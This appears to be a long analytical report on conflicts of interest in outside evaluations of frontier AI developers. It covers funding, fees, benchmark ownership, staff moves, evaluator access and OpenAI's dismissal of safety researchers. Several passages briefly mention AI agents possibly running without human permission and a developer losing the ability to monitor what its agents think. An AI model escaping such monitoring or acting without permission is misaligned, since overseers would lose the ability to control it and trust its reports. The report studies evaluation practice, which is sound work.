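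METR, whose own evaluators had disclosed ties to AI companies, gave the Slack polls little weight. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that it did so because employees had put little effort into their answers and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. METR's summary, quoted on the blog thezvi, describes the surveys and interviews as consistent with a doubling of the company's pace but "challenging to interpret".

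METR's own estimate of a doubling is relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and METR wouldn't have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Test scores alone gave a factor of 1.9 in the main analysis. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that this figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included.

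It would be wrong to conclude from 12 and 2 that the employees exaggerated sixfold. The employees compared themselves with having no AI at all, while METR compared Anthropic with a period in which its staff already had AI tools. Work that AI can't speed up also holds the company back. If staff work makes up 55% of the time it takes to produce a better model and becomes 12 times faster, while training runs and other waiting take as long as before, the new total is

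0.45 + 0.55 / 12 ≈ 0.50

of the old one. The company would move only twice as fast even if every employee's estimate were exactly right.

"Productivity" can also mean several things. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, criticizes Anthropic for publishing the 4x figure without making clear what it meant or how carefully it had done the survey. Redwood still considers surveys of employees and managers among the best available ways to measure such gains, especially for unreleased models. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast, but the median reported gains in the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. If a poll doesn't specify speed or value, its results will mix the two.

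Records of work don't rely on how people feel, but they have other problems. Anthropic's staff were merging 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that the increase still implied that AI coding tools had more than doubled researchers' effective output. The calculation assumes each new line of code is as good as an old one, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

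### Felt and measured speed

METR had a particular reason to distrust self-reports. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes a randomised trial for which METR recruited 16 experienced programmers in early 2025. The programmers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists and estimated how long each would take. METR then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks with AI took 19% longer, relative to those estimates, than tasks without it, but the programmers believed AI had made them 20% more productive.

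They therefore overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.4 (1.20 × 1.19). People can make this mistake without a financial stake in an AI company. It is an example of miscalibration, a mismatch between the perceived and actual size of an effect. Dividing the Slack polls' 12 by 1.4 would still leave more than 8, but there is no good reason to expect the same factor with much stronger models and a different way of working.

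The slowdown finding is now out of date. METR (2026) tried to update the trial and found that many more programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If the people who gain most from AI stay away, the trial underestimates the gain. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part, and it couldn't reliably time people who had several AI agents working at once. The raw results contained some evidence of a speed-up, and METR thought it likely that AI was helping programmers more than it had a year earlier, but it called the data very weak evidence of how much more.

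METR (2026) also analyzed 5,305 transcripts of seven of its own technical staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. An AI judge estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the tasks without AI, and the estimates were 1.5 to 13 times the time the staff actually spent. The METR researcher who did the analysis believed the true productivity gain was substantially lower. People may give AI the tasks it does best, or use it for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have done.

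Knowing about miscalibration may reduce it. In METR's survey of technical workers, its own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they had the earlier trial in mind. They may also have been reluctant to contradict their employer's best-known result, which would have biased their estimates downward.

### Separating a stake from a misjudgement

Employees' miscalibration and their stake in the outcome can bias their answers in the same direction or in opposite directions. In the October polls, both could have raised the answers. In the February survey, employees who overrate AI's help would have been more likely to say it could replace a researcher, while an interest in releasing the model would have made employees less likely to say so. The answers alone can't show how large either effect was.

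Separating them requires employees and outsiders to do comparable tasks with the same model. As in METR's trial, chance would decide which tasks they did with AI, and both groups would estimate how much it had helped. The results might look like this:

| Group | Reported speed-up | Measured speed-up | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside programmers | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| Employees | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1.88 |

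Employees report twice the speed-up that outsiders do, but part of the difference is real, perhaps because employees know the tool better. Employees' reported speed-up is 1.88 times their measured speed-up, compared with 1.25 times for outsiders, so their overestimate is 1.5 times as large. Ordinary miscalibration affects both groups, so it can't explain the employees' larger overestimate.

Working for the developer might not explain employees' high ratings of its models either, because people who already overrate AI may be more likely to take jobs there. Such people would overrate a rival's model too, so the developer could test for this here too by having employees use the same model under both companies' names, assigned at random. Outsiders would have to take the same test, since a famous name may impress anyone. Only the extent to which employees favor their company's name more than outsiders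 do would count as a relatedness effect.

An easier first step would be to split the staff at random and give one half a survey with a neutral title and the other half a survey that explains how the results could affect the release. With 130 respondents, as in Anthropic's March survey, the developer would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between the two groups. With 16 respondents, the difference would have to be about three times as large for the same chance of detection.

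## Money between developers and outside evaluators

Outside evaluators don't draw a salary from the developer, but they still need money to pay staff and to run models, which can be expensive. That money may come from the developer itself, a rival, investors who own part of both, or donors whose wealth depends on AI companies.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, the study that found 68% of the 519 evaluations in system cards to be internal, also traced the money behind the 166 or so external ones, roughly two per card. The same few evaluators worked with several developers, and some had received money from developers they helped evaluate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also describes a small field of specialised private groups, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and a few government agencies.

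The funders were a small, recurring set of philanthropies, companies and governments, and funding was more concentrated among them than chance would produce. If 40 grants came at random from 20 funders, the busiest funder would typically make about five and two or three would make none. A single funder making 15 of the 40 would be hard to explain by chance. Concentration makes evaluators less independent of each other than their number suggests. If six of them rely on a donor who worries mainly about one danger, all six may study that danger and neglect others. Concentration doesn't show, however, that any funder influenced a result.

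Because the study relies on disclosure, it can miss exactly the payments that someone preferred to keep quiet.

### Fees for testing

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers to pay all its outside assessors in cash, credits for using its models, or both, and some decline. OpenAI argues that the field needs stable funding and promises that no payment depends on the results.

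That promise covers one contract at a time. Suppose an evaluator earns $500,000 for each model it tests, and its chance of getting the next contract is 90% after a favourable report but 70% after a critical one. A critical report then costs it $100,000 in expected income, even though both reports earn the same fee. These figures are invented, and no developer appears to have published how often it rehires evaluators after critical reports. Even a guaranteed fee might not make an evaluator neutral, since the flat-fee advisers in Moore and colleagues' experiment still favoured their clients.

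The contract excerpts that OpenAI published classify the terms of its agreement with an assessor as confidential, which makes it harder for outsiders to learn the size of any fee. They also require the assessor to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing its research. OpenAI says it checks publications for confidential information and factual accuracy.

A developer can have control over what an outside evaluator publishes even if the evaluator takes no fee. METR (2026), which takes no payment for such work, disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of METR's post evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol.

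### FrontierMath

A developer can also pay someone to write a test. In November 2024, Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, released FrontierMath, a collection of unpublished maths problems that can take specialists hours or days. The best models at the time solved less than 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved 25.2%. Around the same time, Epoch updated its paper to acknowledge that OpenAI had supported the creation of the benchmark.

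The following month, a contractor for Epoch wrote on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians who had contributed problems hadn't known about OpenAI's involvement. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Its agreement with OpenAI had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until about the time of o3's launch. The original paper, published about six weeks before the launch, didn't mention OpenAI's funding.

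Epoch then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had access to the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to 50 that Epoch was holding back. It had verbally agreed not to train its models on the material.

A developer that has the test problems could gain an advantage without breaking such an agreement. It could release whichever of several versions of a model did best on the test, or collect more training data on the areas of mathematics the test covers. Either would raise the model's FrontierMath score by more than its general mathematical ability. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did either.

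When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and got a score of about 10%, compared with OpenAI's 25%. The gap may partly reflect differences between the tests. Epoch noted that OpenAI might have given the model more computing time or better supporting software, and that OpenAI had used 180 problems from an earlier version of the benchmark while Epoch used 290 from a later one.

The problems Epoch withheld from OpenAI allow a better check. On FrontierMath's hardest tier, which Epoch added in 2025, OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems used for scoring, and Epoch withheld the other 20. In January 2026, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 5 of the 28 problems available to OpenAI (18%) and 10 of the 20 withheld problems (50%). Training on the answers should have produced the opposite pattern. The numbers are small and the withheld problems may have been easier,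 so the result doesn't rule out a modest advantage from access, but a large one is unlikely.

Epoch AI now commits to disclosing any research sponsorship or data access agreement with industry. Its *Support Us* page adds that it aims to charge partners at least as much as industry consultants would, so that it doesn't subsidise the partners' work. Epoch also holds semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio. It says the gains pay for more of its work, but the holdings also give it a small stake in the industry's success, even if no developer ever hires it.

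### Evaluators whose customers are in the rankings

Scale AI grew by selling training data to AI developers. In 2024 it also began ranking its customers' models on its SEAL leaderboards, which use private test questions. In June 2025 Meta, one of those customers, became Scale's largest outside owner when it paid about $14.3 billion for a 49% stake without voting rights. Meta also hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work, and Wang kept his seat on Scale's board.

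Scale replied that it remained independent and would not give Meta its other customers' confidential information. But Reuters reported that Google, which had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale that year, intended to leave, and OpenAI confirmed that it was winding down its work with Scale. Both customers had more reason to worry about Meta learning what data they were buying than about the leaderboards. Still, their departure left Scale with less income from Meta's rivals and more reason to please Meta.

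A company that sells training data and also writes tests can favour its customers without altering a score. If the same team applies the same idea of a good hard question to both, models trained on its data will be better prepared for its tests. No public analysis appears to have checked whether Scale's customers, or Meta, do better on SEAL than on other leaderboards.

Arena started in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and relied on grants and donated computing credits. It became a company in 2025 and raised $100 million in a round led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the university's investment office. That September it began selling developers detailed results from evaluations by its visitors. By December, sales were running at more than $30 million a year, and in January 2026 investors valued the company at $1.7 billion. Its customers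 included OpenAI, Google and xAI, whose models it also ranks. Andreessen Horowitz had also invested in several of the developers Arena ranks, including xAI and Mistral.

Arena's founders say that nobody can buy a place on the public leaderboard or pay to have a bad result removed. Visitors rather than Arena's staff cast the votes, which makes it harder for Arena to favour a customer. But Arena decides how many versions of a model a developer may test privately and how often each model appears.

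*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private versions of its models on Arena before releasing Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good and each measured score had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points above the model's true level on average. A developer that published only that score would get those extra points through luck. Arena replied that any developer could submit several versions before a release. Many of the study's authors had a tie of their own, since they worked for Cohere, which develops models ranked on Arena. The study also predates Arena's paid service, so it can't show the effect of payment. Arena now sells private testing, however, which could let the richest developers buy more attempts.

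### Goodfire and its two developers

Goodfire is a start-up that analyses the internal workings of AI models. Bak-Coleman documents that Anthropic invested in Goodfire's $50 million funding round in April 2025. In November 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire as one of four embedded assessors, along with METR, Apollo Research and Transluce.

Anthropic's investment gives Goodfire a shareholder that would benefit if OpenAI looked unsafe. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese news report, puts the investment at only $1 million, a fiftieth of the funding round. Bak-Coleman notes that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still owns it, but wouldn't rule out the assessment because of it. It isn't clear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

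Goodfire probably has more to gain from pleasing OpenAI. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's leaders spoke with the start-up several times about the company's security breaches and explored buying it for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Goodfire had raised $150 million in February at a valuation of $1.25 billion, so its owners could have sold for more than four times that valuation. IT之家 reports that Goodfire's managers saw more long-term value in staying independent and selling their technology to several developers. That plan gives them a reason to keep OpenAI satisfied as a customer, and OpenAI could also make another offer.

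Goodfire's researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this role looked much like contract work. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish what it discovers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The commercial tie does little harm when the goal is debugging, because OpenAI wants an honest diagnosis. It becomes a problem if the public takes the published findings as an independent verdict on OpenAI's safety.

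### METR and Apollo Research

The two best-known specialist evaluators disagree about whether developers should pay them. METR is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, and has never accepted funding from an AI company. It does accept what it calls "significant free tokens", which let it use models without paying the developers' usual charge per token (a fragment of text). It uses them for general research and engineering as well as evaluations.

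Whether METR is unpaid depends on whether model access and tokens count as compensation. METR says it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, and it lists Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have provided access and tokens for its work. OpenAI, however, counts credits for using its models as a form of compensation. METR's public descriptions of its funding don't put a dollar value on the tokens. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, named free model access as one of the conflicting incentives from which METR was "definitely not immune". Donations could pay for tokens for models on public sale, but only a developer can give access to its unreleased models.

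Barnes also wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI developers, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR has since stopped accepting any donation made by, or at the direction of, an employee of a leading AI company. Even with the stricter rule, METR reported in August 2026 that it had received about $71 million in funding commitments over the previous six months, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*.

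Apollo Research found donations hard to rely on. At the time of its *18 Month Update* (2024), it was still looking for long-term donors who would make recurring donations of at least $1 million, and its leaders were spending much of their time on fundraising. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support the field, and proposes that developers pay into a common fund instead.

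Apollo Research generally charges clients the market rate for its evaluations. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), which Apollo published, argues that evaluators deserve fair pay, as in older industries. Apollo refuses work if the pay depends on the outcome. It also refuses grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and it keeps staff with a financial interest in a company out of that company's evaluation.

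In January 2026, Apollo became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It explained that demand for its work was growing quickly and that a nonprofit would struggle to meet it (Apollo Research, 2026). The new company has investors and a separate team that builds tools for monitoring AI agents. The team's first target customers are companies at the forefront of developing or using such agents. To protect its purpose, Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. It will reserve a second such seat once the board grows to six. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, took the first.

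Apollo could therefore end up selling software to the developers it evaluates. Accounting firms once had a similar arrangement. In 2000, Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million to audit its accounts and $27 million for other services, so Andersen could have lost more than the audit fee by delivering a hostile audit. Apollo's norms, published two months before the change, don't cover product sales.

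METR's policy is not to charge fees, but it still depends on donors and on developers' goodwill. Apollo's income is easier for an outsider to understand because a client pays a market price for a service, but that client is also the company being evaluated. Neither organisation publishes enough for outsiders to compare the amounts involved.

### Donors with a stake in AI

Some of the donations come from people who have invested in developers. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support* records a grant of $2,178,700 to Apollo, after an earlier grant in June 2023. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2021, Anthropic announced its first big funding round, led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It named Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, among the other investors. METR's supporters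 include Schmidt Sciences, which Schmidt founded with his wife. METR has also received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn largely finances.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that an investor in a developer remains connected to an evaluator even when the money passes through a charity. The investor's wealth still rises and falls with the developer's, and the evaluator still needs the investor's next donation. Employees also move between the companies, charities and evaluators, which strengthens the ties. He asks whether readers would trust evaluations of oil companies if an oil-linked charity funded the evaluators.

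His claim is mainly about trust, and he offers no evidence that a donor changed a finding. He borrows the test in METR's own policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail would trust the assessment materially less. An evaluator could fail that test even if all its findings were correct.

He also anticipates the reply that some donors no longer own their stakes personally. Forbes has reported that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit vehicle, so they can't get richer from a favourable evaluation, but the nonprofit would still have more to give away if Anthropic's value rose.

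To manage conflicts of interest, METR relies on its funding rules, a long public list of supporters and a promise to disclose any conflict it can't remove. It argues that independent funding lets it choose its own research and helps keep that research accurate. Having many donors reduces the power of each, provided that no single donor supplies most of the money. Readers can't check this because the published list doesn't include amounts.

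The disagreement depends largely on what these donors want. Someone who has invested in Anthropic and funds research into AI disasters may hope for a reassuring report as an investor and an alarming one as a philanthropist. METR's finding that Anthropic had understated its acceleration could have pleased or annoyed such a person. Donors' money may therefore affect evaluators' choice of questions more than their answers. Tests for catastrophic risk attract donors who fear catastrophe, while tests for less dramatic harms may go unfunded.

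### What money does to findings elsewhere

Bak-Coleman points to medicine, where researchers have studied the effect of sponsorship for decades. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017), a review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, is the standard summary. It covers 75 papers that compared manufacturer-sponsored drug and device studies with studies that had other funding. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as the others to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the studies with other funding found that a product worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would.

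On most standard checks of quality, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, sponsored studies did about as well as the others, and they were more likely to have satisfactory blinding, so poor research methods don't explain the difference. However, their conclusions agreed less often with their own results. The review suggests that the bias comes from sources that the usual checks miss, which could include comparing the product with a weak rival treatment or choosing a dose that favors it. Manufacturers may also sponsor trials of products that already look promising, which would produce a gap without any bias. Because sponsorship wasn't assigned at random, the 1.27 figure mixes the effect of bias with the effect of this selection.

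Trials that compare two companies' drugs are closer to a model leaderboard. The second explanation is weaker for these trials, because two drugs can't each be better than the other. Heres and colleagues (2006) examined head-to-head trials of newer antipsychotic drugs. In 90% of the sponsored trials, the overall outcome favoured the sponsor's drug, so which of the same two drugs came out ahead could depend on who sponsored the trial. An AI developer can similarly influence a comparison by choosing which rival models to test against and what settings to use.

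Credit ratings allow a cleaner comparison because two agencies often rate the same bond. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares ratings from Moody's, which began charging bond issuers in the early 1970s, with those from Standard & Poor's, which charged investors until 1974 and then switched to charging issuers. Standard & Poor's rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did before its switch, but the difference disappeared afterward. Its ratings rose mainly for bonds that were expected to bring larger fees or had weaker credit, where it had the most to gain from a generous rating. Because both agencies rated the same bonds, a change in borrowers' quality can't easily explain this result.

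Ownership seems to matter too. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2017), in *Large shareholders and credit ratings*, found that Moody's gave relatively favourable ratings to companies in which its own two largest shareholders had invested. Arena's investors similarly own shares in developers it ranks, though the comparison is imperfect because Arena's scores come from visitors' votes rather than analysts' decisions.

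No published study appears to have measured how funding affects the results of AI evaluations. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces the payments but doesn't report testing whether paid evaluators give more favorable results. Evidence from medicine and finance makes an effect plausible, but its size can't be inferred from those fields because AI evaluators work under different contracts and some of their tests have answer keys.

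As the Standard & Poor's comparison suggests, researchers could look for an effect by comparing the ranks of Meta's models on SEAL with their ranks on other leaderboards, before and after Meta bought its stake in Scale. If Meta's models rose only on SEAL, ownership would be a likely cause, although Scale could also have changed its tests. Meta may also have too few models on the leaderboards for a clear answer.

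Comparing paid with unpaid evaluations would take more data than the published system cards contain. Suppose half of unpaid evaluations were favourable and payment raised that share by the same factor as in medicine, to about 64%. Researchers would need roughly 420 evaluations, half of them paid, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The 75 system cards contained about 166 outside evaluations, and the public may not know who paid for many of them.

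## Friendships, former colleagues, job prospects and access

Evaluators who take no money from a developer may still have friends there, have worked there, want to work there or need the company's permission to see its next model. No one has measured how these ties affect AI evaluation either, but studies of such ties in science, sport and finance give some idea of what to expect.

### Goodwill

People give friends the benefit of the doubt. An evaluator who finds a gap in a stranger's safety data may suspect concealment, but blame a tight deadline for the same gap in a friend's data. The evaluator may also choose milder wording for a finding because they picture the friend having to explain it to management.

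Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold's 1997 paper *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review* analysed 114 fellowship applications to the Swedish Medical Research Council. Applicants with a tie to a committee member scored about 0.2 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 4, than others with similar publication records. The council didn't let members score applicants they were associated with, so the extra points came from those members' colleagues on the committee.

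In *Persistent nepotism in peer-review* (2008), Sandström and Hällsten repeated the analysis on later medical grant applications, adjusting for differences between committees and for differences in publication habits between fields. Applicants affiliated with a reviewer received a bonus of about 15%. On a score of 6.0, that would be 0.9 points, close to the one-point bonus Tom gave his employer's model in the invented example earlier.

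Connected applicants may have been better in ways that publication records miss. Spain once chose the evaluators for its national academic promotions by lottery, which avoids this problem. In *The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions*, Zinovyeva and Bagues (2015) found that candidates were about 50% more likely to succeed if the lottery assigned them an evaluator they knew well, such as their thesis adviser or a co-author. An increase of that size would raise a 10% chance to about 15%. Some of it could reflect better information, since a contact may know things about a candidate that the application leaves out.

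In figure skating and ski jumping, several judges mark the same performance. Zitzewitz (2006), in *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making*, compared each judge's marks with the rest of the panel's to control for the quality of the performance. Checking whether the gap was larger for the judge's compatriots controlled for the judge's general leniency. Judges favoured athletes from their own countries in both sports. The other ski-jumping judges partly compensated by marking those athletes down, while figure-skating judges seemed to trade votes.

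Who appointed the judges also mattered. National federations chose the figure-skating judges, and the more biased ones were more likely to reach the Olympics. In ski jumping, where a central body chose the judges, bias reduced a judge's chances. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that this worries some experts. Unlike the skating federations, developers have a reason to avoid obvious favouritism, since a verdict from an evaluator known to flatter them would not be convincing, but they still decide which evaluators to invite back.

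These effects may differ in size in AI evaluation. Goodwill may matter less because the consequences of a report on a model are spread over a whole company, whereas a fellowship can make one friend's career. But it could also matter more, since an evaluator may work with the same developer's staff for months and a grant reviewer spends only a few hours on an application.

### Past and future employers

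An evaluator who wants a job at a developer has a reason not to embarrass it. Credit-rating analysts are in a similar position, because they often leave to join companies they have rated. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared such analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. The analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers before switching jobs, but not those of the other companies they covered, so general leniency doesn't explain the inflation.

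Job prospects can also make people more careful. Kempf (2020), in *The Job Rating Game*, found that analysts whom investment banks later hired had tended to issue more accurate ratings than their colleagues. Banks want skilled analysts, and accurate ratings demonstrate skill. AI developers likewise want people who can find real faults in models, so a perceptive, critical report can help an evaluator get hired. That incentive is weaker once the evaluator is in job talks with a particular company, because the company already knows how good the evaluator is.

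This makes the timing of the job talks in METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic important. Bak-Coleman, who reported the talks, doesn't allege that they changed a finding, but the assessment left plenty of room for judgment. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. Members of METR's team also disagreed with one another, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

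How much one person could have changed the result depends on their role. If nine evaluators think Anthropic has sped up by a factor of 2.0 and the tenth thinks 1.6, the average is 1.96 and the median is still 2.0. The tenth evaluator has much more influence if they draft the conclusions or choose which data the others analyse. METR's conflict-of-interest policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, therefore requires staff to write down what the person with the conflict contributed before applying the policy's test of an outsider's trust.

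People also move from developers to evaluators. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR in 2025 and later worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI among others. According to Bak-Coleman, the report credits him under "Evaluations and infrastructure", but its AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention that he recently worked at OpenAI. Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on the risks of persuasion by AI, and the company lists him as a contributor to its GPT-4o system card. He later co-wrote a report by the nonprofit Transluce that evaluated GPT-4o.

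Former employees may favour their old company because they still own its shares or feel loyal to it, but some left because they had stopped trusting it. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, now on Apollo Research's board, refused to sign. OpenAI dropped the demand after journalists reported it. Former employees who had signed would have had a legal reason not to criticise the company, as well as any personal reasons.

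Staff also move from evaluators to developers. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni led an influential 2025 paper on reading AI models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. At the time, Korbak worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute and Balesni at Apollo Research, both of which test developers' models. By 2026 they were both at OpenAI. Evaluators who see colleagues make this move learn that a developer may be their next employer, even if they have no job offer.

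Some people have ties to several kinds of organisation at once. Bak-Coleman documents that Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight, has worked for OpenAI and for Longview Philanthropy, which directs donations. Holden Karnofsky, who helped lead the funder Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and later joined Anthropic himself. In 2023 he said he regularly opened meetings by disclosing the marriage. He also argued that discussions about safety standards couldn't exclude people with such conflicts, including AI companies' own employees. The field is so small that excluding them all would remove much of its expertise.

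### Access

Evaluators need a developer's permission to test its unreleased models or read its internal records, so an evaluator that writes a critical report could lose its next assessment even if no fee is involved. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that true independence depends on whether an evaluator would stop getting work after an unfavourable report.

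Companies sometimes reward favourable treatment with access. Mayew (2008), in *Evidence of Management Discrimination Among Analysts during Earnings Conference Calls*, studied the calls on which companies present their results and take questions from stock analysts. Analysts who had recommended the company's shares were more likely to get to ask a question. An analyst who is denied access can still use the company's public accounts, but an AI evaluator may have nothing comparable.

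METR's *Frontier Risk Report* examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human permission. METR writes that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this influenced both the design of the process and smaller judgment calls. It let companies withdraw silently and set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment.

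It is good practice to leave out a claim that can't be defended, but it is more debatable to leave one out because it is only marginally relevant, especially if flattering claims don't have to meet the same standard. METR also accepted the removal of some interesting details that supported its main claims. It told readers about redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that this was subjective. It stands by those conclusions.

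Letting companies withdraw silently could have biased the report even if every sentence in it was fair. Suppose five companies take part, with risk levels of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 9 on a ten-point scale. Their average is 5.4. If the riskiest company withdraws after seeing its draft, the average falls to 4.5 and readers don't know that anyone left. There is no public sign that a fifth company took part in METR's pilot, but the rules would have allowed one to leave without disclosure.

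In exchange, the companies gave up the right to approve the public report, a change METR calls an improvement on earlier arrangements. They saw a draft only a week before publication. A commenter on METR's summary argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. This was probably true in early 2026. By the autumn, however, Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly promised to admit outside evaluators, and few organisations could do the work, so both companies also had something to lose by refusing METR.

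Anthropic is creating three tiers of access for evaluators, according to Reuters. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the upper two can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge publicly. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological threats, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review.

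Starting small with a new partner is sensible, but it means that SecureBio is judging Anthropic while Anthropic decides whether to give SecureBio a larger role. The quality of its evidence is the only way SecureBio could show that this didn't influence its judgment, and readers won't see any evidence that Anthropic doesn't approve for publication.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He added that "talking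 to METR was my job."

Korbak believes the real reason for his dismissal was different. He had been warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and had implied he leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. In a joint letter, the three said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and top executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

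OpenAI disputes this account. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. It denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company was not more specific about its reasons. Outsiders therefore can't tell which side is right.

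The dismissals could affect evaluations whichever side is right. CNBC reports that Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. If frightened employees are more likely than contented ones to avoid evaluators, interviews with staff will make the company look safer than it is. Evaluators can't correct for this by interviewing more people, because those with the most to report may stay silent.

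Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR, but on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and the other three embedded assessors. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo's terms bar it from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule guards against publishing gossip, but it also gives OpenAI some say over claims for which an employee is the only source.

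### A shared outlook

Evaluators and developers can also agree too easily because they think alike, which can bias a report even without loyalty or fear. If both assume that a certain kind of test would expose a dangerous model, neither will ask what happens if the test misses one.

The best measurement of how professional ties affect evaluation again comes from scientific peer review. *The Sociology of Scientific Validity* (Teplitskiy et al., 2018) examined reviews of 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts submitted to the journal PLOS ONE. It counted the co-authorship links between each reviewer and the manuscript's authors, so a co-author was one step away and a co-author's co-author was two. Each step closer raised the reviewer's score by about 0.11 points on a scale from 1 to 4.

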